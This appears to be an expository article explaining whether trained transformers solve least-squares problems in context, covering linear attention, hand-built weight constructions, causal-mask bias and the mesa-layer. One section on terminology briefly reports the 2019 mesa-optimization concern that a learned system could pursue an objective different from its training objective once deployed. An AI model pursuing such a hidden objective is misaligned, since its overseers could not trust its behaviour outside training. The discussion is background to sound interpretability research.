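# Do trained transformers solve least-squares problems in context? The mesa-layer and the evidence for mesa-optimization

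## In-context learning, attention and least squares

In-context learning is the improvement of a model's predictions as it reads more of a sequence, while its trained weights stay the same. Researchers first observed it in large language models, which often do better on a task when the prompt includes a few worked examples. The computation that produces this improvement is hard to identify, partly because nobody can write down the best possible predictor of text. Small models trained on artificial sequences are easier to study because a textbook formula gives a very good predictor for those sequences, and an experimenter can compare the network's outputs with the formula's.

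Transformers are the architecture behind most large language models. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers solely to predict the next element of synthetic sequences. They argue that the trained networks use least squares to fit a linear model to each sequence they process, with the computation spread over several layers. They call this mesa-optimization, a term from the AI safety literature.

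### What an attention layer computes

A transformer receives a sequence of tokens. In a language model each token stands for a fragment of text, but in these experiments the token at position $t$ is a vector of real numbers, $e_t$. The transformer keeps a vector for each position, and each layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. These vectors are usually called the residual stream. The prediction is part of the vector after the last layer.

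A standard transformer alternates attention layers with small neural networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) that act on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. It uses three learned matrices: $W_q$ turns the current token into a query $q_t = W_q e_t$, while $W_k$ and $W_v$ turn every token into a key $k_{t'}$ and a value $v_{t'}$. The match between a key and the query determines how much of the corresponding value goes into the output. Causal masking restricts the sum to positions up to $t$, so that a prediction cannot draw on later elements. In ordinary softmax attention the layer adds

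$$\Delta e_t = P\sum_{t'\le t} v_{t'}\,\frac{\exp(k_{t'}^\top q_t)}{\sum_{u\le t}\exp(k_u^\top q_t)}$$

to the residual stream, where $P$ is one more learned matrix. (Most layers run several such "heads" side by side and add up the results.) The exponential lets a single well-matched token take nearly all the weight, which makes softmax attention good at copying one earlier token almost exactly. Linear self-attention drops the exponential and the division:

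$$\Delta e_t = P\sum_{t'\le t} v_{t'}\,(k_{t'}^\top q_t) = P\Big(\sum_{t'\le t} v_{t'}k_{t'}^\top\Big)q_t .$$

In the second form, the bracket is a matrix that depends on the context, and the layer applies this matrix to the query. So a linear attention layer contains a small linear model whose coefficients change from sequence to sequence. An older term for such coefficients, fast weights, goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992.

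### Least squares, and why gradient descent can be slow

Suppose we have pairs of inputs and targets $(x_i, y_i)$ and want a matrix $\Phi$ that maps one to the other. Least squares picks the $\Phi$ with the smallest total squared error. Regularized least squares, or ridge regression, adds a penalty on large coefficients:

$$L(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_i\|y_i-\Phi x_i\|^2+\tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|_F^2,$$

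where $\|\Phi\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $\Phi$, and a large $\lambda$ means a weak penalty. The minimum has a closed form:

$$\hat\Phi=\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}.$$

The penalty keeps the inverse well defined when there are fewer pairs than input dimensions, and it stops noise in a few pairs from producing extreme coefficients. In Bayesian terms, $\hat\Phi$ is the most probable matrix given the data if the noise is Gaussian and the entries of $\Phi$ have a Gaussian prior centered at zero.

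The formula depends on the data only through two sums, the summary statistics. The first, $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, has the same form as the matrix inside linear attention, with targets as values and inputs as keys. A single linear attention layer has no counterpart to the inverse in the formula.

Gradient descent gets by without an inverse. It starts from some $\Phi_0$ and repeatedly moves $\Phi$ a small distance in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Without the penalty, one step is

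$$\Phi\leftarrow\Phi-\eta\sum_i(\Phi x_i-y_i)x_i^\top,$$

with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the step size. How quickly this converges depends on the matrix $A=\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $a$, each step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta a$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/a_{\max}$, the error along the steepest direction grows, so the steepest direction caps the learning rate for all the others.

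If two directions have eigenvalues 100 and 1 and $\eta=1/100$, one step removes all the error in the first direction and 1% of it in the second. After a hundred steps, about 37% of the error in the second direction remains. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is the condition number, and a problem with a large one is ill-conditioned. The standard remedy is a preconditioner, a matrix applied to the inputs so that one gradient step makes equal progress in every direction. The ideal preconditioner here is the inverse in the closed form above, and with it a single step from zero reaches the solution. If that inverse were easy to compute, gradient descent would be unnecessary, so the practical question is how well a few layers can approximate it.

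### Regression prompts

Experiments with regression prompts linked trained transformers to least squares. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the value for a new input from a prompt listing other inputs $x_i$ with their values $w^\top x_i$. They drew a new random vector $w$ in 20 dimensions for each prompt. They compared the transformer's error with that of least squares, which is optimal for this problem, and with that of cruder rules such as averaging the values of the nearest neighbours. This kind of comparison can show that a network does about as well as some algorithm, but not whether the network runs that algorithm.

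Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023; first circulated in 2022) went further and compared weights in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. One gradient step from $\Phi_0=0$ gives $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is $\eta\sum_i y_i(x_i^\top x)$, which a linear attention layer can compute exactly. In their main set-up, they trained a single linear attention layer on tasks with ten noiseless pairs and ten-dimensional inputs, and compared it with one gradient step at the best learning rate. Every token held an input together with its target, and only the prediction for the final query counted towards the loss.

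The trained layer and one step of gradient descent had the same loss, and the linear models they produced were almost perfectly aligned. Correcting the trained weights for scale and averaging them with weights constructed to implement that step did not change the loss. The two also matched on inputs larger than any in training, where both got worse. Ten noiseless pairs in ten dimensions determine the answer completely, so exact least squares would have made no error on these tasks. The trained layer made the same error as one gradient step, which is better evidence for gradient descent than a low error would have been.

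Deeper transformers, with $K>1$ linear attention layers, generally outperformed $K$ steps of plain gradient descent. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues needed a variant they named GD++, in which each step also multiplies the inputs by $I-\gamma XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the context. This shrinks the steep directions of the loss more than the shallow ones, so the deeper networks seem to correct for bad conditioning. For a five-layer model, they had to tune a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten parameters in all, and their simple method of averaging weights now increased the loss.

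They also tried prompts in which inputs and targets arrive as separate tokens. A two-layer network then reached the error of one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the error dropped during training, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token. They took this as a sign that the first layer copies each input and its target into one token, and the second layer does the learning. They could train the network only when the first layer used softmax attention rather than linear attention.

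All these experiments train on regression prompts, which forces in-context learning because every training example is itself a small learning problem. The 2023 successor paper acknowledges this limitation. Language models develop in-context learning without such a setup, while learning to predict the next token.

### The prediction task

For that reason von Oswald and colleagues switched to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each next element of a sequence from the elements before it. Their sequences come from a simple dynamical system. It starts in a random state and evolves as

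$$s_{t+1}=Ws_t+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise and $W$ is a random orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths, so apart from the noise the state neither blows up nor dies away. In the main experiments $s_t$ has ten coordinates and a sequence has 50 elements. The training loss is the squared error of the next-element prediction, summed over all positions.

Every sequence gets a new $W$. If all sequences shared one matrix, training could store it in the transformer's weights, and the model could predict well from the current state alone. With a fresh matrix each time, whatever the weights store about one particular $W$ is useless for the next sequence. A model with low error has to infer $W$ from the transitions it has received so far. The obvious way to do this is least squares on the pairs $(s_1,s_2),(s_2,s_3),\dots$, with the in-context objective

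$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

and the prediction $\hat\Phi_t s_t$. The sequence does not come divided into pairs, though. Each token holds one observation, which is the target of one pair and the input of the next. Before a layer can use a pair, an earlier layer has to copy $s_{t-1}$ into position $t$. This copying is token binding.

$W$ has 100 entries and each transition supplies ten equations, so even without noise, least squares needs ten transitions to determine $W$. With fewer, the penalty term determines much of the estimate. Least squares is the natural estimator for the task, but it is probably not the best possible one, because it does not use the fact that an orthogonal matrix of this size has only 45 free parameters.

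Conditioning also affects how quickly gradient descent learns $W$. Without noise, an orthogonal $W$ mostly rotates the state within a few fixed planes, and a random starting state has a larger component in some planes than in others. The inputs therefore cover the space unevenly however long the sequence is, and plain gradient descent would learn some parts of $W$ much faster than others.

Von Oswald and colleagues add two harder variants. Under partial observation, the model receives only a random five-dimensional linear projection of a 15-dimensional hidden state, so it has to combine several past observations to make up for the missing information. Under nonlinear dynamics, the state passes through a nonlinear neural network before $W$ multiplies it, so a linear fit works well only after a suitable transformation of the inputs.

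### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The term "mesa-optimization" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Its glossary calls a system an optimizer if it "internally searches through some space of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, etc." and is "looking for those that do well according to some internally-represented objective function". A base optimizer is an optimizer that searches through algorithms; here, that is the training process that sets the transformer's weights. Mesa-optimization occurs when "a learned algorithm found by a base optimizer is itself an optimizer". This algorithm is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

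The concern behind these definitions is that the mesa-objective may differ from the training objective, so a system that does well in training could pursue something else afterwards. In 2019 the authors had no clear example of mesa-optimization. They thought the closest were recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning on many varied environments, which appeared to run a learning procedure of their own. They also conceded that nobody had a formal specification of optimization. The definition still requires a search and an objective inside the system, and good performance alone doesn't establish either.

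Von Oswald and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimization" to stress that the mechanism is learned in training, not built into the architecture. That is one part of the 2019 definition, and researchers disagree about whether the rest fits.

### The hypothesis

They hypothesize that training on next-element prediction produces a gradient-based learning algorithm in the transformer's forward pass, the computation that turns a sequence into predictions. Under this hypothesis, the model's activations at each position $t$ implicitly encode a linear model $\Phi_t$ of the sequence so far. The first layer combines neighbouring observations into pairs. Later layers use those pairs to lower the in-context objective $L_t$ while improving the conditioning of the problem. The output is approximately $\Phi_t s_t$. Any such algorithm would be a by-product of base optimization, since no one builds it into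 the network.

Several kinds of evidence, of unequal strength, bear on this question. In a single linear attention layer, one can compare the trained weights directly with the weights that a gradient step requires. Deeper networks are much harder to read, and the main tool for studying them is the linear probe, a linear regression from a model's internal activations to some quantity, such as the preconditioned input. A successful probe shows that the quantity is available at that layer, but not that later layers use it. One can also compare the model's errors with those of an explicit algorithm at every context length, though different algorithms may have similar errors. Interventions are more demanding tests. An experimenter can replace a trained layer with one designed to do its supposed job, or train on sequences that all share the same $W$. With a shared $W$, the model doesn't need an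 in-context solver, so the signs of one should disappear. Language models are difficult to test because text comes with no known $W$ against which to check the answer.

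## Weight constructions that solve least squares layer by layer

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed two sets of attention weights by hand, which show what to look for when searching a trained transformer for a least-squares solver. In Proposition 1, a single linear attention head takes one step of gradient descent on the in-context objective. In Proposition 2, a stack of linear attention layers approximates the regularized least-squares prediction, and the error shrinks as layers are added.

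For example, suppose $W$ rotates the plane by 60 degrees, there is no noise, and the sequence starts at $s_1=(1,0)$. Then $s_2=(0.5,\,0.866)$, $s_3=(-0.5,\,0.866)$ and $s_4=(-1,0)$. The model receives the first three observations and must predict $s_4$. Its context contains two pairs, $s_1\to s_2$ and $s_2\to s_3$, which are enough to determine $W$, so least squares without a penalty predicts $s_4$ exactly.

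### One gradient step in one attention head

Proposition 1 assumes that token binding has already happened. From position 2 onwards, each token has three slots:

$$e_t=[\,\Phi_0 s_t,\; s_t,\; s_{t-1}\,].$$

The first slot holds the model's prediction of $s_{t+1}$, the second holds the current observation, and the third holds the previous one. $\Phi_0$ is a starting model that is part of the transformer's weights, so it is the same for every sequence. If $\Phi_0=0$, the first slot starts at zero.

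The output of a linear attention head depends on its four weight matrices only through two products. $W_k^\top W_q$ determines how strongly an earlier token matches the current one, and $PW_v$ determines what the earlier token then contributes. The proposition sets them to

$$W_k^\top W_q=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&I&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad PW_v=\begin{bmatrix}0&\eta I&-\eta\Phi_0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

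The single identity block in the first matrix takes the dot product of the third slot of the earlier token $t'$ and the second slot of the current token $t$, so the match between them is $s_{t'-1}^\top s_t$. Since $s_{t'-1}$ is the input of the pair that token $t'$ holds, the match measures how similar that earlier input is to the current one.

In the second matrix, the block $\eta I$ takes the target $s_{t'}$ from the earlier token, and the block $-\eta\Phi_0$ subtracts the starting model's prediction of that target. Together they give the residual $s_{t'}-\Phi_0 s_{t'-1}$, scaled by the learning rate. Both blocks lie in the top row, so the head writes only to the prediction slot and leaves the two observations unchanged.

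Multiplying each residual by its match and adding up gives the change in the first slot:

$$\eta\sum_{t'=2}^{t}\big(s_{t'}-\Phi_0 s_{t'-1}\big)\,s_{t'-1}^\top s_t=-\eta\,\nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\,s_t .$$

The residual connection adds this to $\Phi_0 s_t$, so the slot now contains $(\Phi_0-\eta\nabla L_t(\Phi_0))\,s_t$, the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step on $L_t$. The activations contain only the product of the updated matrix and the current observation, not the updated matrix itself.

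Under the causal mask, the sum at position $t$ covers every pair the model has received so far, including $s_{t-1}\to s_t$, but not $s_{t+1}$. The step is therefore still full-batch, meaning it uses all the available data. The layer takes this step at every position in parallel, and each position has its own objective $L_t$, with one more pair than the position before.

Proposition 1 adapts an earlier construction by von Oswald and colleagues for regression prompts with tokens $(x_j,y_j)$. In the earlier construction, the keys and queries select the inputs $x_j$, and the values compute $W_0x_j-y_j$, where $W_0$ is the starting model. The layer subtracts the change in the model's prediction from the stored target, so a later layer receives an altered $y_j$. Proposition 1 instead keeps the observations unchanged and stores the prediction in a separate slot.

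With $\Phi_0=0$ and $\eta=1$, the matches in the rotation example are $s_1^\top s_3=-0.5$ and $s_2^\top s_3=0.5$. The head predicts $-0.5\,s_2+0.5\,s_3=(-0.5,0)$, which has the right direction and half the right length. To see why, replace each target by $W$ times its input, which is exact when there is no noise. The prediction becomes

$$\eta\,W\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top\Big)s_t .$$

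The correct answer is $Ws_t$, so one gradient step gives the answer that would be correct for a distorted input. In the example, the matrix in brackets has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, and $s_3$ lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5, which produces the factor of one half.

### Stacking the step under a causal mask

An obvious improvement is to add layers that take further steps of gradient descent. The second step needs the residuals under the updated model, so each token can store the residual of its own pair in an extra slot, which every layer updates. This works if all the examples can attend to one another. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, proved that stacked copies of the earlier regression layer then perform exactly one step of gradient descent per layer. All the tokens draw on the same examples, so their residuals are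 all computed under the same model.

Under a causal mask they don't. An early token has access to fewer pairs than a later one, and it computes its residual with a model fitted to those few pairs. Later tokens then receive that residual, though it is wrong for their own model. In Ding and colleagues' notation, where $w_j^{(l)}$ is the linear model at position $j$ after $l$ layers and $n$ is the number of examples,

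$$w_j^{(l)}=w_j^{(l-1)}+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i\le j}\big(y_i-w_i^{(l-1)}x_i\big)x_i^\top .$$

Gradient descent would have $w_j^{(l-1)}$ inside the bracket, where this formula has $w_i^{(l-1)}$. All positions start from the same model, so the bias appears only from the second layer onward.

In the rotation example, the stacked layers depart from true gradient descent at the second layer. After the first layer, with step size 1, the model at position 2 fits its only pair, $s_1\to s_2$, perfectly, so the residual stored there is zero. The model at position 3 has taken a step on both pairs and maps $s_1$ to $s_2+0.5\,s_3$, so its residual for the first pair should be $-0.5\,s_3$. In the second layer, position 3 receives the stored zero instead and misses this correction. The stacked layers therefore give $(-0.625,-0.217)$, whereas a true second gradient step would give $(-0.75,0)$. Further layers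 change nothing, because every stored residual is now zero even though the model at position 3 no longer fits the first pair.

Ding and colleagues characterized this limit in general. As layers are added, the models converge to a sequence in which each follows from its predecessor:

$$w_{j+1}^*=w_j^*+\frac{1}{\|x_{j+1}\|^2}\big(y_{j+1}-w_j^*x_{j+1}\big)x_{j+1}^\top .$$

This is online gradient descent, which processes one example at a time and does not return to earlier ones. Each step changes the model just enough to fit the current example exactly, which can undo its fit to earlier ones. Online gradient descent normally converges to the least-squares solution only if its step sizes decay, and here they do not. With noisy targets, the model would keep fitting the noise in the latest example, however long the context.

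They tested this with hand-set weights on noiseless regression with 16-dimensional inputs and 40 examples. With full attention among the examples, the error on new queries fell by a constant factor per layer. With causal attention, it leveled off above 0.1. They also computed the infinite-depth limit for longer contexts. For inputs centered at zero, the causal version approached the right answer but needed more than 100 examples to bring the error below 0.01. It was slower still when the inputs had a nonzero mean. The proof therefore rules out a guarantee of convergence, but causal attention can still converge in the easiest case.

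Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of task. When each layer had its own weights, the error was 0.016 with causal attention and 0.0025 with full attention among the examples. The causal network still did much better than the hand-set causal stack on the same number of examples, so it was probably not running the biased algorithm. Full attention also did better in language models. The largest T5 model they pretrained scored 39.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with full attention over the prompt and 30.5% with causal attention. That gap is weak evidence about least squares, because many other things affect a language model's score.

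### Moving the inverse onto the query

Proposition 2 avoids the bias by changing what the early layers compute. The regularized least-squares prediction at position $t$ is

$$\hat\Phi_t s_t=\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top\Big)A_t^{-1}s_t,\qquad A_t=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I .$$

In the notation of von Oswald and colleagues, the sum in $A_t$ is $S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top$, where the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the observations up to $t-1$. One linear attention head can build the bracket on the left. The head doesn't supply the inverse, but the inverse can be applied to the current observation $s_t$ beforehand. If earlier layers supply $x=A_t^{-1}s_t$, then one gradient step from zero with $\eta=1$, using $x$ as the query in place of $s_t$, gives the regularized least-squares prediction exactly.

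Finding $x$ means solving the linear system $A_tx=s_t$. One can do this without computing an inverse by starting from $x_0=s_t$ and repeating

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,(s_t-A_tx_k).$$

The term in brackets measures how far $x_k$ is from solving the system, and the iteration stops changing $x_k$ only when $A_tx_k=s_t$. This is Richardson iteration, which Lewis Fry Richardson used in 1911 for problems in physics. With $\alpha=1$ it produces the partial sums $\sum_{j=0}^{k}(I-A_t)^js_t$ of the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series for $1/a$.

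Each iteration fits into one layer because the expensive part of $A_tx_k$ has the form of linear attention:

$$\Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top\Big)x_k=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}s_{t'}\,(s_{t'}^\top x_k).$$

Earlier inputs serve as both keys and values, and $x_k$ is the query. The token needs a slot for $x_k$ next to its slots for $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$. An identity block in $W_k^\top W_q$ matches the previous observation stored in each earlier token with $x_k$. A block $-\alpha I$ in $PW_v$ writes that observation into the slot for $x_k$. The remaining terms, $\alpha s_t$ and $-\alpha x_k/\lambda$, are scaled copies of vectors already in the current token, and von Oswald and colleagues note that there are several ways to add them. The recursion printed in their methods section lacks the constant term $\alpha s_t$, without which the iteration would not converge to $A_t^{-1}s_t$. The correct form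 is in their appendix, where they use the same idea to approximate the mesa-layer.

The causal mask now causes no bias because earlier tokens contribute only raw observations, which stay the same from layer to layer, and not results computed from their own shorter contexts. Position $t$ updates only $x_k$, using all the pairs available there.

With a constant $\alpha$, this procedure is gradient descent with the operations reordered. Let $B=\sum s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top$. A step on the regularized objective turns $\Phi$ into $\Phi(I-\alpha A_t)+\alpha B$, so after $k$ steps from zero the model is $\alpha B\sum_{j<k}(I-\alpha A_t)^j$. Applying this model to $s_t$ gives $Bx_k$, where $x_k$ is the $k$-th iterate of a Richardson iteration that starts at $x_0=0$. Revising the model $k$ times and applying it to the input therefore gives the same prediction as revising the input $k$ times and applying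 $B$ to it, but only the second method can be built from these layers under the causal mask. The equivalence also means that "preconditioning" and "gradient descent" are not competing hypotheses here, at least as long as the step size is the same in every layer.

The rotation example has no penalty, and $A_3s_3=0.5\,s_3$, so the solution of the system is $x=2s_3$. With $\alpha=1$ the iteration produces $s_3$, $1.5\,s_3$, $1.75\,s_3$ and $1.875\,s_3$. The final gradient step turns each iterate into a prediction.

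| Preconditioning layers before the final step | Prediction of $s_4=(-1,0)$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | $(-0.5,\,0)$ |
| 1 | $(-0.75,\,0)$ |
| 2 | $(-0.875,\,0)$ |
| 3 | $(-0.9375,\,0)$ |

Each layer halves the remaining error. A single gradient step of size 2 would also have been exact here, without preconditioning. But the eigenvalue in the perpendicular direction is 1.5, so if the current observation had pointed that way, a step of size 2 would have given three times the correct vector. No single step size is exact for both directions, but a preconditioner that multiplies the component along $s_3$ by 2 and the perpendicular component by 2/3 makes one step of size 1 exact for any input.

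### How fast the layers converge

As with gradient descent on the model itself, each iteration multiplies the error of $x_k$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a$ by $1-\alpha a$. The iteration converges from every starting point if and only if

$$0<\alpha<\frac{2}{a_{\max}} .$$

The Neumann series, with $\alpha=1$, therefore needs every eigenvalue to be below 2. That holds in the example, but not in the experiments of von Oswald and colleagues unless the matrix is rescaled, as they note in their appendix. The eigenvalues of $A_t$ grow with the context. If each coordinate of the observations has variance one, the eigenvalues average about 49 after 49 observations, so $\alpha$ has to stay below roughly 0.04. The weights fix $\alpha$ for the whole sequence, so a step size small enough for the last positions is smaller than necessary for the early ones.

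Even with the best constant step size, the iteration converges slowly when the eigenvalues are spread out. Let $\kappa=a_{\max}/a_{\min}$ be the condition number. The best step size, $\alpha=2/(a_{\min}+a_{\max})$, multiplies the worst-case error by $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ per iteration. For $\kappa=100$ this factor is about 0.98, so cutting the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 230 iterations. A transformer with six or seven layers would barely reduce the error in the slow directions.

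Letting the step size vary from layer to layer helps a great deal. In the rotation example, an iteration with $\alpha=2$ removes all the error in one direction and an iteration with $\alpha=2/3$ removes it in the other, so two iterations solve the system for any input. Chebyshev iteration applies the same idea when one knows only the range in which the eigenvalues lie. Its update is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha_k(s_t-A_tx_k)+\beta_k(x_k-x_{k-1}).$$

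The last term adds a fraction of the previous step, like momentum in ordinary optimization. With suitable coefficients, the error is eventually multiplied by about $(\sqrt\kappa-1)/(\sqrt\kappa+1)$ per iteration. For $\kappa=100$ that factor is 0.82, and 27 iterations bring the error to 1%. These are textbook results about linear systems, and Proposition 2 gives no rate. In a transformer, the extra term requires one more slot to store $x_{k-1}$, and the coefficients become part of each layer's weights.

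The method is limited because its weights are fixed, while the best coefficients depend on the eigenvalues of $A_t$, which differ between sequences and positions. The stack of layers can therefore only have coefficients that work well on average over its input sequences. On sequences with a very different spread of eigenvalues, it could do worse than expected for its depth, or diverge. The mesa-layer removes this dependence by computing the exact solution at each position.

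*In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) bounds the error of a class of deep linear transformers on noisy linear systems and proves that a broad class of single-layer linear transformers is fundamentally limited on the same systems. This limit is consistent with the distortion in the one-step prediction above, which no single $\eta$ can remove.

### When the observations hide part of the state

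Both constructions assume that $s_{t+1}$ is a linear function of $s_t$, up to noise. This assumption fails in the partially observed task. Ignoring noise, the hidden state evolves as $h_{t+1}=Wh_t$, but the model receives only $s_t=Ch_t$, which has $n_s=5$ coordinates while $h_t$ has $n_h=15$. Two different hidden states can therefore produce the same observation but different next observations.

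Von Oswald and colleagues get around this by concatenating the last $k$ observations into one vector $z_t$. Going back to the hidden state at the start of this window, one can write

$$z_t=\begin{bmatrix}s_{t-k+1}\\ \vdots\\ s_t\end{bmatrix}=O_k\,h_{t-k+1},\qquad O_k=\begin{bmatrix}C\\ CW\\ \vdots\\ CW^{k-1}\end{bmatrix}.$$

One step later, $z_{t+1}=O_kWh_{t-k+1}$. If the columns of $O_k$ are linearly independent, $z_t$ determines the hidden state, and $z_{t+1}=\Phi_kz_t$ holds exactly with $\Phi_k=O_kWO_k^\dagger$, where $O_k^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $O_k$. This requires $O_k$ to have at least as many rows as columns, so $k\,n_s\ge n_h$. With $n_s=5$ and $n_h=15$, three observations are enough.

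A transformer can use this without access to $W$, $C$ or the hidden state. Its first layer has to copy the last $k$ observations, not just one, into the current token. The later layers can then run the same least-squares construction with $z_t$ as the input, and the last block of $z_{t+1}$ is the prediction. This makes the regression larger. A map from 15 input coordinates to 5 outputs has 75 unknown entries, and each usable transition supplies 5 equations, so even without noise it takes 18 observations to determine the map. For nonlinear dynamics, the MLP layers could compute the transformation of $s_t$ that a linear fit needs.

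Noise can make the best $k$ larger than the minimum, because averaging over older observations reduces the effect of the noise. Von Oswald and colleagues show in an appendix that, with Gaussian noise, the most likely next observation given the last $k$ is still a linear function of them. Their derivation establishes that a good linear predictor exists, but ordinary least squares may not be the best way to estimate it from 50 observations, because successive windows overlap and their prediction errors are correlated.

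### Existence and training

These propositions show that linear attention layers can fit a linear model to their context at every position of a sequence, even under a causal mask. Experimenters can also check trained networks for signs of these constructions. If training finds the construction in Proposition 1, the weight products of a one-layer network should consist of a few scaled identity blocks in known places. If it finds a construction like the one in Proposition 2, the vector $A_t^{-1}s_t$ should become easier to recover from the activations as depth increases.

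These constructions do not establish that training finds such weights. The 2025 paper on linear dynamical systems separates three questions: whether a suitable transformer exists, how complex it has to be, and what algorithm a trained transformer encodes. Its proofs address only the first two. An architecture that can run one algorithm can usually run many others. The causal stack that Ding and colleagues analyzed and the stack in Proposition 2 both consist of linear attention layers, but for the same three observations one tends to $(-0.625,-0.217)$ and the other to $(-1,0)$. We can determine which of them, if either, training produces only by examining the weights of trained networks.

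## The mesa-layer: attention that solves least squares exactly

Von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer to compute in one step the least-squares prediction that the stack in Proposition 2 only approximates. They also meant it to test their hypothesis that trained transformers use several layers to approximate a least-squares fit. If they do, a network with a mesa-layer should predict at least as well with fewer layers.

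### Definition

Like ordinary attention, the mesa-layer uses learned matrices to turn each token into a key, a value and a query. At every position $t$, each head then looks for the linear map from keys to values that has the smallest regularized squared error on the tokens so far:

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_{\Phi}\;\tfrac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\|v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\|^2+\tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\|\Phi\|_F^2 .$$

The head applies this map to the query and adds $P\hat\Phi_tq_t$ to the residual stream. Keys therefore act as training inputs, values as their targets, and the query as the test input. Each head learns its own $\lambda>0$. If the columns of $K_t$ and $V_t$ are the keys and values up to position $t$, the closed form is

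$$\hat\Phi_tq_t=V_tK_t^\top\Big(K_tK_t^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\Big)^{-1}q_t .$$

The two summary statistics are $V_tK_t^\top$, the sum of target times input, and $K_tK_t^\top$, the sum of input times input. Linear attention uses only $V_tK_t^\top$, while the mesa-layer also uses the regularized inverse of $K_tK_t^\top$ to correct the query for how unevenly the keys cover the input space. Both matrices stay the same size as the context grows, so the layer can make its next prediction without storing earlier tokens.

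With the tokens of Proposition 1, suitable weights set $k_{t'}=s_{t'-1}$, $v_{t'}=s_{t'}$ and $q_t=s_t$, and the layer outputs the regularized least-squares prediction of $s_{t+1}$. In the 60-degree rotation example, the query $s_3$ is an eigenvector of $KK^\top$ with eigenvalue 0.5, so the prediction is the true answer $(-1,0)$ multiplied by $0.5/(0.5+1/\lambda)$. This gives $(-0.333,0)$ for $\lambda=1$, $(-0.833,0)$ for $\lambda=10$ and $(-0.980,0)$ for $\lambda=100$. The prediction for $\lambda=1$ is worse than the $(-0.5,0)$ that one gradient step gives, even though the layer solves its regularized regression problem exactly. The penalty at $\lambda=1$ is too strong for two noiseless pairs, but it could help with noisy data, which is why the strength is a learned parameter.

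Garnelo and Czarnecki had already introduced an attention layer with this closed form, which they called "intention", in *Exploring the Space of Key-Value-Query Models with Intention* (2023). Von Oswald and colleagues note that it is exactly the mesa-layer without the causal mask. In one of Garnelo and Czarnecki's architectures, the intention module returns the fitted weights instead of a prediction, so it needs no queries. Adding the mask means each head must solve a different regression at every position instead of one per sequence, and the new problem was how to solve them all efficiently.

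### What the penalty does at its extremes

When $\lambda$ is very small, the term $I/\lambda$ dominates the matrix inside the inverse. The inverse is then close to $\lambda I$, and the output is close to

$$\lambda\,V_tK_t^\top q_t .$$

This is linear attention multiplied by $\lambda$. The output shrinks to zero as $\lambda\to0$, but scaling the output projection $P$ by $1/\lambda$ can compensate. In the rotation example with $\lambda=0.01$, the layer produces $(-0.00498,0)$. Multiplying by $1/\lambda=100$ gives $(-0.498,0)$, almost the same as one gradient step.

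At the other extreme, as $\lambda\to\infty$, the layer approaches ordinary least squares, or the least-squares solution with the smallest coefficients if there are too few pairs to determine a unique one. So a single learned number, $\lambda$, sets where a head falls between the one-step learner of Proposition 1 and the many-layer limit of Proposition 2.

### Updating the inverse one token at a time

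Let $R_t$ stand for the inverse $(K_tK_t^\top+I/\lambda)^{-1}$. Computing it from scratch at each position takes on the order of $n_a^3$ operations, where $n_a$ is the number of coordinates in a key. But a new token only adds $k_tk_t^\top$ to the matrix inside, and the Sherman-Morrison formula, published in 1950, shows how such an addition changes an inverse:

$$R_t=R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t},\qquad R_0=\lambda I .$$

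This method of refitting a regression as data arrive is called recursive least squares. Each update takes on the order of $n_a^2$ operations. According to von Oswald and colleagues, the mesa-layer needs two more vector-matrix products and two more vector-vector products per step than standard self-attention. After computing $R_t$, the layer replaces the query $q_t$ with $R_tq_t$ and then applies linear attention.

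For $\lambda=1$, the rotation example starts from the identity matrix and makes two updates, one for the key $s_1=(1,0)$ and one for $s_2=(0.5,0.866)$:

$$R_0=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad R_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad R_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.467&-0.115\\-0.115&0.6\end{bmatrix}.$$

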